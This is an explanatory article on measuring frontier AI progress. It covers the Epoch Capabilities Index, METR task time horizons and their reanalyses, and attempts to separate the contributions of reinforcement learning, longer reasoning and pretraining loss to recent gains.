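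The distance between two models on the same test is the difference between their values of $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is a model's score, divided by the slope. On Test 1, the middle model is (0.847 + 0.847)/0.1, or 16.9 points, above the older one. On Test 2, the newer model is (0.405 + 1.386)/0.1, or 17.9 points, above the middle one. The newer model is therefore about 35 points above the older one, although they have no test in common. Judging by the predicted scores, neither test could have compared these two models well on its own, because Test 1 is nearly too easy for the newer model and Test 2 is nearly too hard for the older one.

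The answer depends on the slopes, which these four scores can't determine. If Test 2 had a slope of 0.2, the newer model would be only 9 points above the middle one, with an ECI of 145.9. Estimating a slope requires results from several models of different strengths. When only one model links two tests, the link is only as accurate as that model's two scores. If the middle model's developer had trained it on questions like those in Test 1, it would look too far ahead of the older model, and the error would carry over to every model compared with the older one through it.

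Real data have many more links. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They assumed nothing about release dates or training compute, yet the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly over time.

Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method to fit capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which gives a range of plausible values for each. Adding 10 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes give little information about its capability.

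Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because almost all the available scores are close to zero, where the curve is nearly flat. The estimates should improve once stronger models start to succeed.

### How far the index covers images

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* includes some visual benchmarks. Its 2025 data included GeoBench, in which a model must work out where a photograph was taken, and VPCT, which tests whether a model can predict simple physical events from a picture. But the index offers separate scores only for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model could improve a great deal on visual tasks with little change in its overall score, or its overall score could rise because of coding alone.

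A single capability number misses a good deal of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models did better on GeoBench than their overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. The researchers see these results as weak evidence that the two developers concentrate on different skills. Across benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained on average 71% of the variation (R² = 0.71).

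An evaluator could fit the same formula to visual benchmarks alone. They would need several benchmarks that have some tested models in common, such as MathVision, CharXiv and MMMU-Pro. They would also need to remove questions that models can answer without seeing the image and correct the scores for guessing.

### The standing in November 2026

Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's 169. Hong reported a few days later that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, a five-point lead is about four months of progress.

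Small differences between models should be interpreted cautiously. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. GPT-6 Astra's score differs by three points between two Epoch AI publications, which is more than its two-point lead over Fable 5.1 in Lee's analysis. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change without the model being retested. A trend should therefore be plotted using scores from a single version of the index.

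Lee's separate scores also show how much a model's score depends on the choice of benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI puts these scores on the same scale as the general index, so a mathematics score of 170 means the model did as well on mathematics tests as a model with an overall ECI of 170 would be expected to.

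Selective reporting is another possible source of error, because some of the data come from developers' own announcements. Epoch AI also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad for the developer. These sources don't correct for models trained with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI sees some evidence that such training is more common among developers of open-weight models. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind.

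A ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the points have no natural meaning, so a reader can't tell from the gain what a model can now do.

### Measuring models in hours of human work

METR's time horizon uses a unit that people understand, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. When agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people do, so the horizon does not measure how long the model works.

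The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If no reliable times are available, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task. Agents then attempt each task six times.

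For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ is the human time in minutes. At $p$ = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. For example, with $\alpha$ = 4.2 and $\beta$ = 0.6, the horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success (%) |
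|---|---|
| 26 minutes | 80 |
| 1 hour | 66 |
| 128 minutes | 50 |
| 8 hours | 24 |

A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore still complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and it fails on a third of one-hour tasks. The 50% is an average over tasks of the same length, and the model's chance of success can differ widely between them. METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

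The 80% horizon is less informative than it appears because the curve has only two parameters and can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) explained that a model that improves on long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because the whole curve becomes flatter. In the example, lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 while keeping the 50% horizon at 128 minutes would reduce the 80% horizon from 26 minutes to 19, even if the model had become no worse at short tasks.

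### Time Horizon 1.1

METR's first results, in March 2025, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of just under an hour and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different evaluation software and tested 14 models again:

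| Model | First version (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Confidence interval, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. METR attributes most of the differences between its old and new estimates to the new tasks and chance, and a smaller part to the software. The scaffold also had some effect, since GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old setup.

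Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for models released since 2024 it was 89 days. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that figure still uses the old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

The new version is weakest at the top of its range, where the best models now are. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the other 26. Models soon succeeded on most of the tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate their limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

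At that point, details of the calculation also began to matter. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated some of the horizons. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

### The November 2026 update

METR then added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months.

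Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a press description of 27 hours as about a working week, but it is closer to three and a half working days. Faisal also notes that most human times in the new set are estimates. The update therefore extends the measurement range but does not remove the main doubt about Time Horizon 1.1.

A rough check gives a slightly slower pace. The increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the newer tasks are harder, so this doesn't contradict the 3.6-month doubling time. The exact rate depends on which tasks and models a forecaster compares.

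The ECI gives a similar rate, but converting between the two scales can produce large errors. Ho and colleagues found a good fit between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), with the yearly gain in capability corresponding to a doubling of the horizon about every four months. When the ECI was launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling. If GPT-5, with an ECI of 150 and a horizon of 3.6 hours, is the starting point, this rule gives horizons of about 50 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 100 hours for Claude Fable 5.2. Both are well above the 27 hours that METR reports as the maximum for public models. The harder tasks may explain some of the gap, or the relationship may have changed since 2025.

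### Between 2 and 30 minutes

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data, and gave each task its own difficulty, so that tasks of the same length could differ.

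The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

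Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest. Their method did better than METR's on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 period. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the flat region affects the past trend more than current values.

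They also found that repeated attempts by the same model at the same task gave much less new information than METR's formula implies. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Adding tasks would therefore improve the estimates much more than repeating the existing ones, as is also true of ordinary benchmarks.

Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model a general ability score as well as a horizon. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the method's corrected horizons did. So METR's chart tracks overall ability on these tasks well, even where its horizons in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian accept that growth has been exponential so far, but warn that the line could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than those tested,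 and that a straight-line fit would not show this.

### When the human times are wrong

The other main uncertainty is how long the tasks really take people. METR counts only successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people gave up or failed. It also treats the average of a few attempts as exact. A reanalysis from late November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carries both problems through to the final results:

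| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer |
| Shift all times by the typical difference between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Any of the variations tested | Doubling time changes by less than 10% |

The doubling time is robust to a uniform error in task lengths because it depends on ratios. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, a five-hour horizon becomes 11.5 hours and a ten-hour horizon becomes 23, but the second is still twice the first. The absolute numbers matter much more for judging whether a model can do a day's work.

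An error in METR's time estimates that grows with task length would change the trend. METR may have assigned its stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look too short, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. Bad guesses could instead make long tasks look too long. For instance, if the longest tasks take half as long as METR estimates, the 27 hours become 13.5, and the doubling time in the rough check above rises from 4.2 to 5.3 months.

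METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because the people it hires don't know the project. Its horizons are closer to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in that time. Ignoring failed attempts biases the times in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured whether the two biases cancel out.

These checks concern existing releases. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) describes four differently shaped trends that fit the data about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

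### Horizons outside software

In 2025, METR compared horizons across several domains and found that they were far shorter for visual computer use than for software, although it describes similar exponential growth in each. OSWorld scores from that time are consistent with that gap. In January 2025, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent failed most OSWorld tasks, although the median one takes a person only about two minutes. If longer tasks are harder, its horizon was probably below two minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month later, had a horizon of about an hour on METR's software tasks.

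Agents have since become much better at using computers, but how many hours this has added to their time horizons is uncertain. The original OSWorld is now too easy to measure those horizons. On OSWorld 2.0, whose median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%. Its horizon on these tasks is probably above 1.6 hours if the score counts only fully completed tasks, but could be well below that if the score includes partial credit.

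The time horizon may not suit every visual task. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos. This makes sense, since a long video takes a person a long time to watch even if the question is easy. They also cite a study from April 2026 in which human time poorly predicted success on many kinds of economically useful work. The Remote Labor Index gave a similar result.

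*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also applies the method to mathematics, fitting horizons to problems from a website that combines mathematics with programming. The horizons ranked models in nearly the same order as a different formula in which success falls exponentially with human time. But the paper describes its values as specific to the benchmark, because they depend on the kind of problem, the attempts available for each model and how the researchers measured human time. A ten-minute horizon on these problems is therefore not equivalent to a ten-minute horizon on METR's tasks.

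*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to avoid much of the expense of timing people. The method estimates each task's difficulty from models' successes and failures, as the ECI does for whole benchmarks, then uses METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to about 2.26 times as much human time, with an R² of 0.81. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded human time, but the R² was only 0.45. The conversion also assumes that the 2.26 multiple holds at every difficulty, so it should work worst for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, because tasks of very different lengths in that range have almost the same difficulty.

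Horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies appear far shorter than those on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data published by OpenAI and Google on tasks that their staff gave to models. According to Faisal's summary, the horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam estimates that values derived from METR's chart and the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long.

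Real work is less tidy than METR's tasks, and success often depends on someone's judgement instead of an automatic check. But the 80% level makes the gap look larger if some of the requests are impossible. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible whatever their length, even a perfect model never gets above 80%, and its horizon at that level doesn't measure how long it can work. Naam's comparison would be more convincing at 50%, or with the impossible requests removed.

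OSWorld 2.0 could support a proper measurement of time horizons for visual computer use. An evaluator could run several successive releases on its 108 tasks with the same scaffold and budget, count only fully completed tasks as successes, and plot the success rate against the time each task takes a person. If the success rate doesn't fall steadily as human time rises, a time horizon would be misleading, and an ability score like the ECI, fitted to the same results, would be the better scale.

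## Working out how much of the progress between releases is due to reinforcement learning

The ECI and METR's time horizons measure how fast released models are improving, but they don't identify the causes. Between two releases, a developer may change the pretraining, the RL, the length of the model's answers and the scaffold, often all at once. RL also teaches models to write longer answers, so even a comparison of one model before and after RL combines gains from better reasoning with gains from longer reasoning.

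Public evidence suggests that RL and longer answers together produced most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025, and that better pretraining has mattered again since early 2026. Nobody outside the companies can yet tell how much RL contributed by itself. Nearly all of this evidence comes from text tasks, mostly in mathematics and programming.

### Comparing models at equal length

An evaluator can separate the effect of training from the effect of length by running both models at several token limits and plotting score against tokens used. The gap between the two curves at one length is the gain at equal length. The gap between the models' scores at their own usual lengths is the total gain. In this invented example, the starting checkpoint normally writes about 1,000 tokens and the finished model about 30,000:

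| Tokens per answer | Starting checkpoint (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 40 |
| 3,000 | 33 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 35 | 64 |
| 30,000 | 35 | 75 |

The total gain is 45 points, from 30% to 75%. If RL is counted first, at 1,000 tokens, it adds only 10 points, and longer answers add the other 35. If longer answers are counted first, they add 5 points to the starting checkpoint, and RL adds the other 40. Both orders are valid, because 30 of the 45 points appear only with both RL and longer answers, and crediting those points to one or the other is a matter of convention. Reporting both comparisons is better than reporting a single percentage.

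The evaluator has to set the token limits in advance. Sorting existing answers by length doesn't work, because models write most on the hardest questions. When a model reaches the limit, the evaluator should ask for its best answer, or the test will mark unfinished reasoning as wrong. If the starting checkpoint always stops early, it can use its spare tokens on more attempts, and the most common answer is the one scored. For agents, total tokens or cost per task is a better measure than the length of one message. For vision-language models, the image resolution should also stay fixed, since a larger image gives the model more visual tokens.

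Few developers publish such curves. The philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) describes an earlier analysis of a first-generation reasoning model. RL notably improved the model's performance at a fixed reasoning length, but it also let the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer, and the extra length contributed much more. In terms of the example, Ord credits the shared points to length.

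### Reasoning training as an algorithmic gain

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much extra pretraining compute would match the improvement from turning a model into a reasoning model. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the result was about 9. For Claude models, the estimates were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Since the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts, Epoch AI treats this as an algorithmic improvement, perhaps a larger one than the transformer architecture on these benchmarks.

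Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet can be roughly split between training and longer thinking. About half of the gain appeared without extended thinking. The halves are on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain is roughly a factor of 3.2 from training times another 3.2 from longer thinking.

By this estimate, training accounts for more of the progress than in Ord's account, but the comparison doesn't hold output length equal either. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the half attributed to training comes from longer output. Extended thinking then multiplied the tokens by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI also had to assume that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training, and calls its estimates highly uncertain.

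The gains varied a good deal between tasks. Scores on about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models barely improved at identifying where photographs were taken (GeoBench) but did notably better at predicting simple physical events (VPCT). A tenfold gain on mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how much the same training improved performance on image tasks.

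### Ord's argument about the cost of RL

Ord argues that RL had been cheap for a reason that was about to disappear. The argument has five steps:

1. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times more RL.
2. The trend continued after o1. On a later chart that joins the training of o1 and o3, 10,000 times more RL compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.
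3. Developers could afford such increases because RL began as a tiny share of training.
4. That share had stopped being tiny. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already spending as much compute on RL as on pretraining, and other developers were probably not far behind.
5. From there, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the cost of the whole training run several times over.

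The arithmetic behind the last three steps is easy to check. In this table, pretraining costs 1 unit.

| RL compute before the increase | Total cost before | Total cost after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

Ord expected a further tenfold increase to bring perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Most of the remaining gains from compute would have to come from longer answers, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

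The essay also makes a much bolder estimate of how much RL it would take to match another step between GPT generations. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, and Ord cites estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, one more step of that size would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute, which is infeasible for the foreseeable future.

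### How well the premises hold up

The cost arithmetic and the conclusion that tenfold increases in RL could not stay nearly free are both sound. The slopes are much less certain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the hundredfold range from the charts themselves. Taken literally, a rise of 33 points per hundredfold increase means that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times more RL, and the later chart gives about 7,400. The figure of 10,000 is a reasonable rounding, but the bolder estimate of 1,000,000 is very sensitive to small changes. Using the first chart's own ratio of slopes, 1.8 instead of 2, reduces it to about 285,000.

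The training chart doesn't control for answer length either. If o1's answers grew during RL, as R1-Zero's did, the gain from RL at a fixed length was even smaller than the chart suggests, which supports Ord's argument. But longer answers also increase the compute needed for each training step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps, which would halve the slope even if every tenfold increase in steps were as useful as before. A developer who kept answers short during training might avoid some of this extra compute.

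Most of the evidence comes from AIME. Ord also reports that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to match it on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. This fits the rule that ten times as much RL gives the same gain as three times as much inference only if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. Ord infers that tenfold difference from the pattern, so the comparison can't confirm the rule.

The assumption that slopes stay fixed is the weakest part of the argument. The ScaleRL experiments showed that changing the training recipe can change both how fast a run improves and where it levels off. Extra RL also helped larger models more in the experiments by Tan and colleagues, and helped models with more pretraining more in the chess experiments. A slope measured on o1 and o3 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of RL on a model with much better pretraining.

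Readers of the essay also objected that extra inference can't always replace RL. In the invented example, the starting checkpoint levels off at 35%, and no number of tokens gets it to 75%. The exchange rate between RL and inference applies only where the older model's curve is still rising. An experiment could settle this for a particular model by giving the version before RL 100 times its usual tokens, in longer answers or in many attempts, and checking whether it catches up. Ord in effect replies to the objection in the essay by accepting that RL makes longer reasoning useful. The disagreement is partly about whether to attribute the gains to RL or to the longer reasoning.

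Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of where recent gains came from. A reader's comment there suggests comparing how fast inference costs and time horizons double. If the horizon and the cost of completing a task at that horizon both double every four months, an hour's worth of human work costs the same as before. Progress depends on ever more expensive inference only if the cost doubles faster. Among computer-use agents, inference scaling alone doesn't explain at least one gain, since GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 in roughly half the time per task. That gain could have come from pretraining, RL or faster software, but not from working longer.

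### The forecast that RL compute would catch up

Josh You of Epoch AI had reached a milder version of Ord's conclusion in May 2025. OpenAI had increased RL compute about tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations, and their compute was growing about fourfold a year. Josh You forecast that RL compute would catch up with the largest runs within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months. After that, it could grow only as fast as overall training compute.

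The starting point was hard to pin down, because the few published figures differed enormously:

| Model | Estimated RL compute (operations) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ | under 0.01% |

Starting from the R1 estimate, RL compute had to grow about 170-fold to reach 10²⁶ operations. If RL compute grew tenfold every four months while frontier compute grew fourfold a year, RL would catch up in about 11 months.

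The R1 estimate, which assumed about 2 trillion generated tokens, now looks too high. By DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero used about 5.3 million rollouts, which would total only about 210 billion tokens even if every one had reached the length limit. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's RL compute at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The comparison isn't exact, because R1 went through other stages. But with the quantity growing tenfold every four months, even a fivefold overestimate would delay the forecast by only about three and a half months.

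Grok 4 suggests that xAI reached that point early, within two months of the forecast. The other leading developers haven't published their RL compute, so nobody can check the forecast for them. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that, according to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. Some of those models were the best available when they came out. Anthropic therefore advanced the frontier without especially large training runs, which suggests that better methods or data produced much of the progress that Ord and You expected to come from compute.

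The forecast was about compute, and You noted that better data or algorithms could keep reasoning models improving after compute growth slowed, but also that developers might run out of suitable problems to train on.

### Why progress sped up from 2024

If RL drove progress, progress should have sped up when RL became common. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both dates are close to the release of o1 in September 2024, but April is five months before it.

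The early date could be noise, since a fitted break between two trends can easily move by several months. It could also mean that RL was already helping before models reasoned at length, as a commenter in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* suggests. The commenter points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was unusually good at programming and roughly matched o1 on software tasks. If so, sorting models into "reasoning" and "non-reasoning" puts some of RL's effect in the wrong group.

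Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and scoring how well they predicted later results, mainly those from the following six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the data can be explained without a sudden break.

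The fourth measure, built from the machine-learning problems in WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, unlike in the settings where developers have concentrated their RL. We would expect this pattern if RL mainly improved the skills it trained. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little data to rule out an acceleration.

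Epoch AI does not credit RL alone for the faster progress. Heavier RL, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so a trend line can't separate their effects. The three measures on which progress sped up all depend heavily on mathematics and programming, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than three.

Developers sped up at different times, which helps a little in isolating RL's contribution. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the forum writer nostalgebraist separated the ECI by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to coding agents helping with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests that it could be the same change as OpenAI's, with large-scale reasoning RL arriving later at Anthropic. The pattern fits this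 explanation, but Anthropic hasn't published the RL compute figures that would confirm the timing.

Model size may also explain some of the progress between releases. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew a METR graph of Anthropic's models and found that the data matched a jump at the first Mythos model, which belongs to the family of Anthropic's largest models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. With so few models, a jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart. A larger model would also learn more from the same RL if the results of Tan and colleagues apply here.

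Progress has not slowed as RL's share of compute has grown. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable part of compute spending. METR's doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, which is still almost exactly tenfold a year. The best ECI score also rose about 20 points in a year, from 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, although Epoch AI refitted the index in between. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had been steady.

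None of this refutes Ord's narrower claim about low-compute RL, because other things improved along with RL. The best evidence of these other improvements comes from pretraining.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the evaluator calculates this loss, also called log-perplexity, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token and averaging the results:

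$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

This is useful for attribution because the loss is measured on the pretrained model, before RL, and longer reasoning doesn't lower it. When two releases have the same loss but different benchmark scores, the difference probably comes from something after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and gave examples of this. The figures below are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a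 Japanese summary of the post. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than either but scored 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140, which supports Epoch AI's assumption that they differed mainly in later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to RL. That is probably right, but the 22 points also include the effects of longer answers and any change in SFT, so they are an upper estimate of RL's effect at equal answer length.

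Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) extends the inference to the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The loss changed little over that time, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress must have come after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

The record may understate pretraining progress, however. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and loss is an average per token. If two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 225, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 225, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. A switch to longer tokens can therefore mask an improvement, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this. The test set is also small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact.

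In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that an ordinary explanation should be considered first. In this account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research in one model around March 2026, and had spare compute for several larger runs. If so, the faster fall is partly due to the delayed use of earlier research, and it may not last.

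Converting the fall in loss into index points and attributing the rest of the gain to RL would give RL a large negative share. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, or about 3.6 points for every 0.01. At that rate, the recent pace of OpenAI's loss reductions would add about 56 points a year from pretraining alone, but the best models of any developer gained about 20. The conversion evidently doesn't hold over this range. Loss on OpenAI's code may fall without a matching improvement elsewhere, or each further reduction may add fewer index points.

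Pretraining and RL also depend on each other. If a better pretrained model learns more from the same RL, part of the gain comes from the two stages together, like the 30 shared points in the equal-length example. For example, Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 had both a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than the company's earlier models, but we can't tell from the two curves how it would have scored with last year's RL.

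### Data that would isolate RL's share

A pretraining experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) shows how to do the attribution properly. To separate the effects of better data and better model recipes, Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of public data and recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved scores as much as using 12 times more compute, and better recipes as much as using 3.7 times more. The two effects were mostly additive, and adding them without any interaction explained 88% of the variation in scores. The models were tiny by commercial standards, and larger ones may benefit less from careful data selection.

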